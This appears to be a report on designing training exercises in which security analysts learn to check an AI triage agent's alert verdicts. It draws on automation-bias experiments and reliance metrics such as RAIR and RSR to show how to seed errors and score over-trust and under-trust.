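Stating the AI's accuracy on the exercise's own alerts also lets trainees work out how many errors to look for. In Bono's trial, an analyst who found the one alert the AI had wrongly dismissed could have concluded from the stated 95% accuracy that the AI was right about the other 19 it had marked harmless. Designers can prevent this by quoting accuracy figures from a much larger set of alerts and varying the number of errors from session to session.

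A single overall figure would mislead trainees. They need to know how often each kind of verdict is right (67% of escalations and 92% of dismissals) and what share of attack alerts the agent misses (33%). The first two figures hold only at the exercise's base rate of attacks. In a SOC where 1% of alerts are attacks, about 99.6% of the same agent's dismissals would be right, but only 7% of its escalations.

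Designers also have to decide whether to show the agent's confidence in each verdict. *First Impressions* cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which showing a model's confidence helped people calibrate their trust when estimating house values. But a seeded error has no genuine confidence score. If designers give all the wrong verdicts low scores, trainees can find them without reading any evidence. Scores from an agent's natural errors on similar alerts would be a fairer guide for setting the scores of seeded ones.

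### Deciding before or after seeing the verdict

The exercise can show the AI's verdict with the alert, as most products do, or ask trainees to judge the alert first. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used a common form of the second approach, in which participants made a prediction, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision.

The main benefit is that the trainer can see whether the verdict changed the trainee's decision. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer that a person relied on an AI if they already agreed with it. Suppose a trainee wrongly dismisses the inbox-rule alert. If she first chose to escalate it and changed her mind after reading the verdict, she over-trusted the agent. If she chose to dismiss it before seeing the verdict, she misread the evidence and needs practice in investigating alerts.

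Evidence from other occupations suggests that deciding before seeing an AI's assessment gives limited protection against its mistakes. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal judgements. People were more accurate when they judged a case before seeing a wrong AI assessment than when they judged it afterwards. Seeing a correct assessment before judging appeared to help in the first experiment, but the difference was not significant in the larger second one. The comparison shows that wrong assessments did harm, but not that people who have already decided will keep their judgement when they see one.

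In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an assessment alone and then another with AI advice. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's answer, and the advice had a stronger effect under time pressure. Security trainees might likewise give up a correct first decision, especially near the end of a two-hour session.

An analyst who investigates every alert before reading the agent's verdict saves no work by having the agent and gets no practice in choosing which verdicts to check. One compromise is to ask for a first decision on 15 of the 60 alerts, including two examples of each kind of agent error, and show the verdict immediately on the rest.

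### Writing a fair seeded error

A seeded error is fair if the agent's reason is plausible and trainees can find the evidence against it. If the reason is obviously weak, trainees learn only to spot weak reasons.

Designers can start with a real verdict on a similar harmless alert and adapt its explanation, as Bono did with emails. They should keep the small doubts that real explanations contain. For example, Bono prints an explanation that classifies an email as harmless but includes the caveats that the sender was new and the domain's reputation was unknown. If such doubts appeared only with wrong verdicts, trainees could identify those verdicts by tone.

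The agent's search history should be accurate. Designers can run each listed search on the range and save the results, so that a trainee who repeats a search gets the same result. The mistake then lies in the agent's conclusion or in a search it never made. AIDA's Adversary distinguishes these two cases, challenging a verdict either because the collected evidence contradicts it or because specific evidence that could change it is missing. Trainees need practice with both. They can find the accountant's travel booking, which contradicts the verdict, by reading the agent's results, but they need to run a new search to find the inbox rule.

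Trainees also should not be able to spot an error just because the AI's investigation was thin. For each false dismissal that rests on searches that returned nothing, designers could include about four correct ones that do the same, roughly the proportion in ALERT-BENCH. Trainees would then have to work out what each search could have found.

The last step is to test the AI's error on analysts. Designers can show the alert without the AI's verdict to several analysts who do not know the answer. If few of them recognise the attack, the designers should make the evidence easier to find or drop the alert. They can then show the alert with the verdict to a second group. If nobody accepts the verdict, the AI's reason for it is too weak to provide practice.

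### A checking routine from a commercial SOC

Trainees also need a method for checking verdicts. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, worked with a commercial SOC on a procedure that puts an analyst's questions in a fixed order:

1. Relevance: what does the rule detect, and does that matter on this network?
2. Additional alerts: has this alert appeared before, and what other alerts surround it?
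3. Context: what does the computer involved normally do, and what did it do this time?
4. Attack evidence: what is the supposed attack, who is behind it, and is there any sign that it succeeded?

The researchers first watched how analysts worked without the procedure. Five interns, each with about three months' experience, thought aloud as they investigated alerts. The researchers replayed the network traffic of ten recorded attacks into the SOC's sensors, changing the dates and addresses to fit, which produced 22 attack alerts. They added 178 real alerts that did not need escalation and divided the 200 alerts into sets of 20, each containing one attack. Two analysts worked through each set, for a total of 400 investigations.

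The analysts looked at context in 97% of their investigations, but at relevance in 53%, additional alerts in 48% and attack evidence in 58%. They often relied on memory, dismissing an alert because they remembered that kind as common. Only one searched the SIEM to see how often an alert had fired before. Some also jumped between questions. Eight times, one analyst opened a log, checked an address, realised it was the wrong log and started again.

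About a year later, the researchers added a tool to the SIEM with a tab for each of the four steps. It filled in simple facts, offered ready-made searches and let analysts tick off what they had checked. Four other interns used it on 18 of the original alerts, for a total of 36 investigations. The table compares only the attack alerts, because the second study contained a much higher share of them.

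| Information the analysts considered | Without the tool (44 investigations) | With the tool (20 investigations) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 100% |
| Additional alerts | 50% | 100% |
| Context | 98% | 95% |
| Attack evidence | 89% | 100% |
| Median number of actions | 8 | 5.5 |

Analysts with the tool gathered more kinds of information in fewer steps. But they took no fewer actions on alerts that needed no escalation, and some simple cases took longer. One analyst established that no connection had succeeded, which was enough to dismiss the alert, but went on checking whether the address was malicious.

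This is modest evidence for the routine, because the two groups were small and worked a year apart, and the tool displayed some of the information automatically. The comparison also measured what analysts looked at, not whether they decided correctly. In an earlier evaluation by Kersten and other colleagues, following the procedure raised the odds of a correct classification by 167%. An analyst who was right 60% of the time would then be right about 80% of the time.

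Neither study involved AI verdicts or tested the procedure as training, but the procedure would be easy to adapt. A trainee can compare the agent's search history with the four steps and start with any step the agent skipped. The second step deserves extra practice because the junior analysts skipped it in about half of their own investigations.

### One false dismissal, from verdict to debrief

Alert 23 in the exercise reports a new inbox rule in the accountant's mailbox, created at 3:09 a.m. The agent dismisses it with a confidence of 0.93. Its explanation reads: "The user regularly creates filing rules. No email left the company, and her laptop shows no sign of malware." Trainees can open its search history:

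| Agent's search | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox rules created by the accountant | Previous 90 days | Four rules, all filing newsletters |
| Email forwarded from her mailbox to outside addresses | 3:09 to 4:09 a.m. | No records |
| Malware alerts on her laptop | Previous 24 hours | No records |

Every fact in the explanation is true, and all three searches worked. But the two empty results can't show that the accountant created the rule, because the rule hides email instead of forwarding it, and an attacker with her password doesn't need to touch her laptop. The agent also skipped the second step of the routine, which is to look for related alerts.

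A trainee starts by reading the new rule. Unlike a rule for filing newsletters, it moves any message containing "invoice" or "bank" to an unused folder and marks it as read. She then opens the audit record, finds the address that created the rule and searches for other alerts involving it. The search returns the five alerts for failed logins and the accountant's 3 a.m. login. The sign-in records show that the same address tried 38 accounts that night and got into one.

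This is enough to overrule the agent. The trainee escalates the alert and writes down the evidence: "Rule created from an address that tried 38 accounts. Agent did not check who created it." She also reopens the 3 a.m. login, which she had accepted 20 minutes earlier as a business trip. The exercise records both her first decision and the correction.

Alert 41 tests whether the analyst has learned to check the evidence or has just become suspicious of inbox rules. A sales manager created an inbox rule at 2 a.m., and the agent dismisses the alert for almost the same reasons as before. But this rule came from a hotel network where the manager had already logged in on her registered phone, and no other account had problems involving that address. The dismissal is right, so escalating the alert would be under-trust.

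In the debrief, the trainer puts the agent's searches beside the trainee's and asks what each search could have found. Trainees who accepted the false dismissal will have had different reasons. One may never have opened the search history, and needs to practise reading beyond the summary. Another may have read it and taken the empty results as proof that there was no attack. A third may have found the attacker's address but not recognised it from the earlier alerts.

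Trainers should also expect complaints about verdicts that were right. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (2026) describes a training system for emergency call-takers. About 28% of the "errors" that trainees reported were cases where the system had correctly enforced a protocol they found difficult. The system responds to each report with recordings, activity logs and the reasons for its assessment. A triage exercise needs the same kind of record so that trainers can use evidence to settle disputes. The trainer should also reveal which mistakes the designers seeded, or trainees may leave with a false idea of how often their own SOC's agent is wrong.

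### EduSOC

*EduSOC* (Higgins, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes a classroom exercise that uses AI in a different role. Students work in a simulated SOC that runs in a web browser. It generates alerts about suspicious logins, malware, data theft and other threats, along with matching logs that students can search. Each alert has a hidden label that records whether it is genuine.

Students can question five AI colleagues, who represent triage, local IT, the network team, identity management and the incident lead. A program gives each colleague the findings its role would have, and a language model turns those findings into conversation. The network colleague can discuss firewall activity, for example, but can't confirm who owns an account. Their instructions forbid them to reveal the label or tell students whether their conclusion is right. If a student asks about a suspicious login,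 the identity colleague might report repeated failures and an unusual success, then suggest looking at the authentication records, which the student has to interpret alone.

A session lasts about 90 minutes. After a short briefing, small groups investigate the alerts and submit a classification, their confidence, their reasons and a recommended action. The instructor can add incidents while the groups work, and ends the session with a debrief on their decisions.

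Higgins and colleagues tested EduSOC with three university classes and matched the before-and-after surveys of 50 students. The surveys had ten multiple-choice questions to test knowledge of SOC work and five questions on which students rated their confidence in doing it from 1 to 5.

| Class | Students | Knowledge, out of 10 | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management undergraduates | 11 | 7.18 to 7.27 | 3.02 to 3.64 |
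| Security postgraduates | 19 | 6.00 to 7.95 | 3.29 to 3.56 |
| IT and management undergraduates | 20 | 6.60 to 6.90 | 3.14 to 3.51 |
| All | 50 | 6.50 to 7.38 | 3.17 to 3.56 |

Knowledge rose significantly overall, but nearly all the gain came from the postgraduates, and neither undergraduate class improved significantly. Confidence rose significantly in all three groups, and most among the management students, whose knowledge hardly changed. The management students had started with the highest knowledge scores and so had less room to improve, but a trainer should still be wary of treating confidence as a sign of learning.

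Students rated the exercise 4.53 out of 5 for engagement and 3.95 for usability. Their views of the AI colleagues were mixed. One student wrote that "the chatbots were useful, they guided me on what to search", but others got vague or inconsistent answers or did not know which colleague to ask.

The study had no comparison group or follow-up, and it used the same ten questions before and after the session, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. It did not measure how students judged AI verdicts, because EduSOC teaches triage with AI colleagues that supply evidence but never give verdicts. Designers could adapt it by adding a triage agent whose recorded verdicts are sometimes wrong, while the five colleagues continue to supply the facts students need to check those verdicts.

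### Cloud Range's exercises with AI errors

At least one company, Cloud Range, is developing team exercises that include wrong AI advice, according to Amoroso in *When You Train Your SOC, Don't Forget the AI*. In some, the team must choose between trusting an AI recommendation and investigating further. In others, the AI suggests an incorrect action that the team has to spot and correct. A third type simulates attackers who try to manipulate the AI.

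The exercise Amoroso describes is close to the training in this report, but his account is promotional. He runs TAG, a research and advisory company, and his article praises Cloud Range's product on Cloud Range's own website. He reports no results and does not explain how designers write the errors, how often they occur or whether teams can find the contrary evidence in the logs. A SOC considering such an exercise could ask Cloud Range to demonstrate one simulated error and the search that exposes it.

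## Whether meeting AI failures in training reduces over-trust

Seeded errors are worth writing only if encountering one changes how trainees treat the AI's next verdict. The closest experimental evidence comes from simulated process control, in which participants monitor an automated plant and step in when something breaks. Most participants were engineering students. None of the experiments used security alerts, and the computer aid was a simple diagnostic tool rather than a language model.

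### The spacecraft simulation

Most of these experiments come from one group at the Berlin Institute of Technology, which used a simulation called AutoCAMS. The participant looks after the air in a spacecraft cabin. Five subsystems automatically keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range until a valve leaks or a sensor fails. An automated aid then raises an alarm and names the fault, and in most versions also recommends what to do. The participant chooses a repair, which takes 60 seconds. If the diagnosis was wrong, the alarm stays on.

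Before accepting a diagnosis, participants can check it by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. Two to four readings are enough to test most diagnoses. Participants also have to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, so checking competes with other work, as it does in a SOC. The researchers logged every click, so they could measure checking as the share of the useful readings that a person opened before ordering the repair.

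The aid can misdiagnose a fault, raising the alarm but naming the wrong cause, or it can miss the fault and raise no alarm. A misdiagnosis is like a triage agent's wrong written verdict, because the analyst has a specific claim to test. A missed fault is more like an attack alert that the agent closes on its own, since nothing prompts anyone to look.

### Wrong diagnoses in training

The group's first experiment on this question had 24 participants. The aid gave some of them wrong diagnoses during training, while a control group was only told that it might fail. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly. But they did not check the readings more often while the aid was silent, when it could have missed a fault.

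Near the end of the experiment, the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis, and about 21% (roughly five people) followed it. That is too few to tell whether the training prevented errors, unless nearly all of them were in the control group. Those who made the error had generally checked less. The experiment is therefore good evidence that encountering failures makes people check more, but weak evidence that it reduces mistakes.

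### Missed faults in training

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested the other kind of failure, in which the aid misses a fault. Their 24 engineering students spent four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. Half the students practised with an aid that handled all ten faults correctly, while the other half practised with one that raised no alarm for two of the ten.

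People can easily overlook an unannounced fault, and then they learn nothing from it. The researchers therefore had students record every fault they noticed and told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid was right about the first nine. It then missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| Measure | Met missed faults in training | Only warned about failures |
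|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Did not notice the first missed fault in time | 18% | 80% |
| Did not notice the second missed fault in time | 18% | 22% |
| Useful readings opened before accepting a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The 18% and 80% represent about two of 11 people and eight of ten, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. A warning by itself did very little. After missing a single fault during the test, however, the warned group learned almost everything that the other group had learned in training.

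Training therefore mainly gave participants their first lesson earlier, when a mistake did no harm. This could matter more in a SOC than in the simulation, because an unnoticed fault in the spacecraft soon pushes the readings out of range, while a dismissed attack may produce no visible sign for weeks.

The last two rows of the table, however, show that students who had learned to watch for missed faults were no better at checking diagnoses. About three-quarters of them accepted the wrong one.

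### Why people learn about one kind of failure

Bahner and colleagues do not fault the students for this narrow learning. An aid's occasional failure to raise the alarm is little evidence of whether its diagnoses are right, and a sensible person adjusts trust only in the part that failed. Research on simple warning systems similarly distinguishes compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) from reliance (taking no precautions while it is silent). Misses and false alarms seem to affect the two differently, although researchers have disagreed about how independent they are. One earlier process-control study, however, found that distrust spread from one function to another.

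The two failures also require different routines. A trainee who has seen several false escalations may learn to open alerts that the agent flagged and look for an innocent explanation, such as the accountant's trip. To find a false dismissal, she has to open alerts that the agent did not flag and look for signs of an attack. Even if she distrusts the agent in general, she may not have this habit, and so may miss the new inbox rule. Applying the spacecraft findings to alerts in this way is an inference, because the Berlin group tested misdiagnoses and missed faults but not false alarms.

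A later experiment by other researchers, which added a week's delay between training and test, supports the distinction. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. The aid was fully reliable for some, misdiagnosed faults for others and missed faults for the rest. In the test, everyone worked for three hours and encountered both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults showed very strong automation bias when the aid misdiagnosed a fault. Across the experiment, misdiagnoses led to far more automation bias errors than missed faults did.

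*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, also treats wrong advice and missing advice as separate problems. Practice with visible wrong dismissals may not teach analysts to search closed cases, which is another reason to match a course to how the SOC uses its AI.

### A single mistake at the start

The best evidence that meeting a failure reduces errors comes from the second of two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). In it, 88 engineering students learned the task over two days and worked with the aid on a third. For half of them, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before a final mistake. The researchers had told all the students to expect a longer session, so they couldn't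 guess when it was about to end.

| Correct diagnoses before the final mistake | Followed it, no earlier mistake | Followed it, one earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

One early mistake cut the error rate by about three-quarters. The result was only just statistically significant. Under an exact test, which suits such small counts, chance alone would produce a difference this large in either direction about 5% of the time.

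Participants who met the early mistake also rated their trust in the aid much lower afterwards. Their ratings recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but never quite reached those of the other group. The difference in checking persisted even as trust returned. Over the two-hour sessions, participants who had met the early mistake opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and took no longer to reach a decision. A trainer who only asked people how much they trusted the AI might have concluded that the lesson had worn off.

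Trust rose while the aid kept being right, but people were no more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. The researchers had expected long periods of reliable performance to do more harm. Two hours may be too short to see the effect, since Manzey and colleagues point out that habits of over-trust develop over months or years in real workplaces.

People with no earlier experience of a failure followed the wrong diagnosis about as often as participants in the group's original experiment (about 21%), but much less often than participants in two other Berlin experiments (43% and about 74%). One possible reason for the gap is that they knew the task better. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), a shorter account of the same experiment, adds that people had to pass a 45-minute practical test of finding faults by hand before they could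 take part. The experiments differed in other ways too, but this possibility gives trainers some reason to teach triage without AI first.

### People who check and still miss the mistake

The rise from 92% to 97% in checking looks too small to explain the whole drop in errors. How attentively people checked may explain part of it, a factor Manzey and colleagues had already noticed in their first experiment. In that experiment, 42 students worked with one of three versions of the aid, and another 14 worked without it. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without the aid identified the same fault correctly.

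Eleven of the 18 had opened all the readings they needed to tell that the aid was wrong, but had spent no more time on each one than usual. The students who caught the mistake slowed down when a reading didn't fit.

In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 people who accepted it, six had skipped some of the readings. The other five had opened them all, but four of those could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, which it would have been if the aid had been right, but it had been much too low. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could give no clear reason.

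An analyst can make the same mistake with a log search. She might open the audit record for the accountant's new inbox rule, see a date, a name and an address, and close it without noticing that the address is unfamiliar, yet her investigation would look complete in a record of her clicks.

Trainers could guard against this by asking trainees to write down what they expect to find before they run a search. For the inbox rule, a trainee might write, "If she made this rule, it came from an address she has used before." An unfamiliar address is then harder to overlook. None of the Berlin experiments tested this technique, but it targets the error they found.

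Participants also checked less thoroughly when checking took more effort. In the first experiment, they opened 98% of what they needed when two readings were enough to test a diagnosis, but completed 91% of the steps when they also had to change a setting and watch the effect. Those with the most automated version of the aid were the most likely to skip the extra steps. An exercise in which one click exposes every mistake would give analysts little practice with the checks they are most tempted to skip.

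### Can training prevent automation bias?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Two years later, Manzey and his colleagues cited the review when they suggested that training should include practical experience of failures, so he does not seem to have thought its conclusion ruled out such training.

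The two positions are compatible if "prevented" means "eliminated". Some people in the Berlin experiments still made the error after meeting the same kind of failure. Two of 11 missed each unannounced fault, and two of 44 accepted the second wrong diagnosis. The experiments also support the review's pessimism about instructions. The researchers had warned every participant to cross-check the aid, yet 80% of those who received only the warning overlooked the first fault the aid missed.

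The results suggest that meeting a failure makes people check more for that kind of failure, and probably makes them less likely to be fooled by it again, at least on the same day. It gives little or no protection against other kinds. The evidence for more checking is stronger than the evidence for fewer errors, which rests on a few dozen people and on differences of six or seven errors between groups.

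The lesson was also unusually easy to apply in the simulation, because the second wrong diagnosis came from the same aid, on the same equipment, and could be caught by checking the same few readings. False dismissals of security alerts vary much more. A trainee who has learned to question a search that returned nothing may still accept a travel booking for the wrong week as evidence that an alert is harmless. A SOC should therefore expect a smaller benefit than the drop from 20% to 5%, unless its exercise includes several versions of each mistake.

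### Experiments with newer AI systems

Research on newer AI systems has focused on other remedies. *Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts most of them into two groups. Some encourage people to consider the evidence themselves, for instance by making them stop and think before accepting an answer. Others try to show how reliable the system is, through explanations or statements of confidence.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists examples of remedies that researchers have tested, including general warnings, disclaimers, highlighted text and descriptions of when an AI tends to fail. In one field experiment, researchers trained management consultants in prompt engineering (how to word requests to a language model), then examined how much they relied on the AI for tasks beyond its abilities. These remedies mostly tell people about mistakes or change how an answer looks,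 whereas people in the spacecraft experiments encountered the mistakes themselves.

The experiment by Jones and colleagues with conversational assistants comes closer. Early experience made people wary of a wrong assistant only when they learned the right answers. This agrees well with the process-control results, because participants in the simulation also found out when they had been wrong. A failed repair left the alarm on, and Bahner's students got a report after each unit.

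People also check less when they use language models. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment on medical questions in which people with access to AI checked facts significantly less often and gave worse answers. In another study it cites, several people considered a chatbot more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

Language models may make the problem harder than it was in the simulation. The spacecraft aid gave a short diagnosis that participants could check against a few numbers. A triage agent can write a fluent argument for its verdict, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that fluent and persuasive text may strengthen automation bias. Trainees who have learned to check a diagnosis against numbers may not have learned to find the weak step in a written argument.

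*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied how an AI presented its advice and whether it added explanations in ordinary language. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of all trials, but about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. The different presentations changed how often people followed the AI but did not make them detectably better at telling good advice from bad.

This experiment did not train anyone, but a training exercise could easily have the same result. Trainees who have just met several false dismissals may overrule the agent more often without picking the right verdicts. They would catch more attacks but also reopen many harmless alerts. The spacecraft experiments can't rule this out, because Manzey and colleagues did not report how often the early mistake led people in their second experiment to reject correct diagnoses.

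### When failures teach too much distrust

In the simulation, extra checking almost always counted as an improvement. The researchers had told participants to check every diagnosis, and each check took seconds. Analysts can't reinvestigate every alert the AI dismisses, so training that makes them generally suspicious of it could do more harm than good.

If a course leads an analyst to recheck 20 more dismissals a day, at five minutes each, the extra work takes an hour and 40 minutes. If about one dismissal in 940 hides an attack, as in the earlier example with a base rate of 1%, rechecking 20 at random has about a 2% chance of finding one. Spending that time on dismissals with a specific weakness, such as a run of empty searches, should find more attacks.

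Other research gives some reason to worry about lasting distrust. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier work on "algorithm aversion", in which people wrongly avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Malamas and Koutras reported a similar pattern among people who noticed an early error in a simulated SOC, but their study design could not show that the error caused it. *The Decision to Verify* also cites a study in which people kept relying too little on a model even though it explained its answers.

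The Berlin results are more reassuring. Trust fell sharply after one mistake but largely came back, and the extra checking that remained took no measurable extra time. In the experiment with a week's delay, the groups' differences in trust from training disappeared during the test session. But participants in these experiments saw the aid get most diagnoses right. An exercise packed with mistakes gives trainees no such chance to regain trust. Strong distrust would be correct for an agent that fails constantly, but not for one in their SOC that is usually right.

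Correct AI verdicts that resemble the AI's mistakes, such as the verdict on the sales manager's inbox rule, should help most if they come soon after the mistake, when analysts are strongly tempted to escalate every inbox rule.

### Order, spacing, feedback and repetition

None of these experiments compared early failures with late ones, or failures bunched together with failures spread over several days. Designers can still use the results as a reasonable starting point.

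| Stage | What trainees meet | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Triage without AI | Attack alerts and harmless ones, with no verdicts | The Berlin students learned to find faults by hand before they used the aid |
| First failures | About ten correct verdicts, then one mistake of each kind, with correct verdicts in between | People learned mainly about the kind of failure they had met |
| Recovery | About 20 correct verdicts, including some that resemble the earlier mistakes | Trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover |
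| Second failures | New versions of each mistake, at unpredictable points | A later failure shows whether trainees learned a way of checking or only remember one case |
| Return session | New alerts, a week or more later | Most of the experiments tested people on the same day |

The ten correct verdicts at the start are a precaution against early distrust. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, a mistake on the first fault did no obvious lasting harm, so designers with little time could shorten this run. The run also gives trainees time to begin relaxing before the first mistake, so they find out how they behave when an agent has been right for a while.

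The trainer should give feedback soon after each of the agent's first few mistakes and say what kind of mistake it was. In *Understanding human management of automation errors*, McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013) divide the handling of such errors into detecting, understanding and correcting them. A trainee who hears only "the agent was wrong" can detect the error but doesn't know which check would expose the next one. If she hears "the agent searched for forwarded email, but this rule hides email", she knows what to look for.

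In the later stages, trainees may come to depend on immediate feedback after every alert, but at work nobody tells analysts when they have just accepted a false dismissal. Designers can withhold the answers until the end of the second round of failures. If performance drops sharply without feedback, the trainees need more practice before the trainer relies on the result.

It is harder to decide how many times trainees should see the AI fail. One mistake changed behaviour for two hours in the simulation, and two missed faults were enough to change the behaviour of most of Bahner's students. A SOC has more kinds of mistake to cover, and several look different each time. Two or three examples of each kind, spread over at least two sessions, would be a sensible first attempt. The return session should use a new attack, because trainees who remember that the accountant's account was compromised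 can get the right answer without checking.

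## Scoring an analyst's judgement of the AI

The number of alerts analysts get right is a poor guide to whether their judgement has improved when they return for another training session. Better measures exist, but they come mostly from research outside security. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people rely on AI advice, 20 of which used novices. The formulas for these measures work equally well for analysts, but the typical scores may not apply to them.

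### Why the number of correct decisions misleads

In the 60-alert exercise, the triage agent judges 52 alerts correctly but dismisses four attack alerts and escalates four harmless ones. Suppose four trainees work through it. Ana accepts every verdict. Ben corrects three of the four false dismissals and three of the four false escalations, but overrules four correct dismissals. Carla corrects three false escalations but no false dismissals, and overrules one correct dismissal. Dan escalates every alert.

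| Trainee | Correct decisions, out of 60 | Attack alerts missed, out of 12 | Harmless alerts escalated, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 52 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 54 | 1 | 5 |
| Carla | 54 | 4 | 2 |
| Dan | 12 | 0 | 48 |

Ben scores only two points more than Ana, although he finds three attack alerts that she misses. Carla ties with Ben but misses four times as many attack alerts. The total score penalizes a missed attack and an unnecessary escalation equally, and agreeing with the agent is correct on most alerts.

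Accuracy is still the most common measure in this research, and Raees and Papangelis found it in 16 of the 22 studies. Eight studies counted how often people agreed with the AI, and eight counted how often they changed their minds after seeing its advice. On agreement, Ana scores 100%, Carla 93% and Ben 83%, but these scores don't measure whether they were right to agree.

### Separate rates for over-trust and under-trust

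A trainer learns more from four rates, one for each combination of verdict and mistake.

| Rate | How to calculate it | Ben's result |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust in dismissals | False dismissals accepted ÷ all false dismissals | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Over-trust in escalations | False escalations accepted ÷ all false escalations | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Under-trust in dismissals | Right dismissals overruled ÷ all right dismissals | 4 of 44 (9%) |
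| Under-trust in escalations | Right escalations overruled ÷ all right escalations | 0 of 8 (0%) |

The over-trust rates should include only AI errors that the trainee could have caught from the available evidence. The under-trust rates miss needless rechecking, because a trainee who spends ten minutes confirming an obviously correct verdict still agrees with it. The trainer has to look for this rechecking in the time records.

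Combining the rates can hide the most important one, how often people override wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations to the AI's advice raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points with one style of advice and 3.8 with another. But people did not override wrong advice more often. They overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without. Someone who saw only the combined score might conclude that explanations helped people catch the AI's mistakes.

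The rates also need a comparison with unaided decisions. In the Microsoft trial, analysts accepted more of the false escalations than of the false dismissals, but the control group's mistakes showed that the emails behind the false escalations were harder to judge. In a training exercise, this comparison can come from the analysts who test the alerts beforehand without the AI's verdicts, or from the trainees' own first decisions.

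### First decisions and changes of mind

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures for tasks in which a person decides, sees the AI's advice and decides again. Both measures use the person's first decision.

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first decisions that the person corrects after right advice ÷ all cases in which the first decision was wrong and the advice was right.
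- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first decisions that the person keeps despite wrong advice ÷ all cases in which the first decision was right and the advice was wrong.

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Cases in which the first decision already matches the advice count towards neither measure.

In the 60-alert exercise, analysts make a first decision on 15 alerts, and the agent is wrong about four of them. Suppose Ben's first decision is right on three of those four, and he keeps two of those right decisions after seeing the agent's verdict. His RSR is 2/3. On the 11 alerts that the agent judged correctly, his first decision is wrong four times, and he corrects three of those mistakes, so his RAIR is 3/4. The other eight alerts don't affect either score.

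On one of those eight, Ben made the same mistake as the agent before he saw its verdict. If he keeps that answer, it counts as an error in the over-trust rate but not in RSR. The trainer needs both numbers to tell whether the verdict changed Ben's mind (RSR) and whether he failed to catch the agent's mistake (the over-trust rate).

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 crowd workers, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers picked the reviews so that the AI was right about half of them. With plain advice, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%. That means people abandoned a right answer 28% of the time, almost as often as they abandoned a wrong one (30%). They seem to have been reluctant to change their minds whatever the quality of the advice, although the researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

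When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, people abandoned wrong answers 39% of the time and right ones 31%. This is weak evidence that they could tell good advice from bad, and the rise in RAIR was only borderline significant. A trainer can likewise compare a trainee's RAIR with 1 − RSR. If the two are about equal, the trainee is not distinguishing the agent's good verdicts from its bad ones.

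RAIR and RSR can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations raised RAIR but lowered RSR, so people followed the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong. The agent's pattern of errors also affects how well people adjust their reliance. The 46 participants in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* did this worse when the AI's training data contained too many cases of one disease. Trainers should therefore not compare trainees who worked with different agents.

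Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two reasons why someone does badly with an AI. A person may follow it too often or too rarely, or may follow it about the right amount but on the wrong cases. Suppose a trainee and the agent disagree about 20 alerts, and the agent is right about 12. She follows it 16 times, including 11 of the 12 times it is right. With one point for each correct final decision, four numbers describe her result:

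- *R* = 20, the best possible score if the evidence can settle every alert.
- *R*ₘ = 16, the best possible score for anyone who follows the agent 16 times, since at least four of those verdicts must be wrong.
- *B* = 14, her actual score.
- *R*₀ = 12, the score for always following the agent, which beats always ignoring it.

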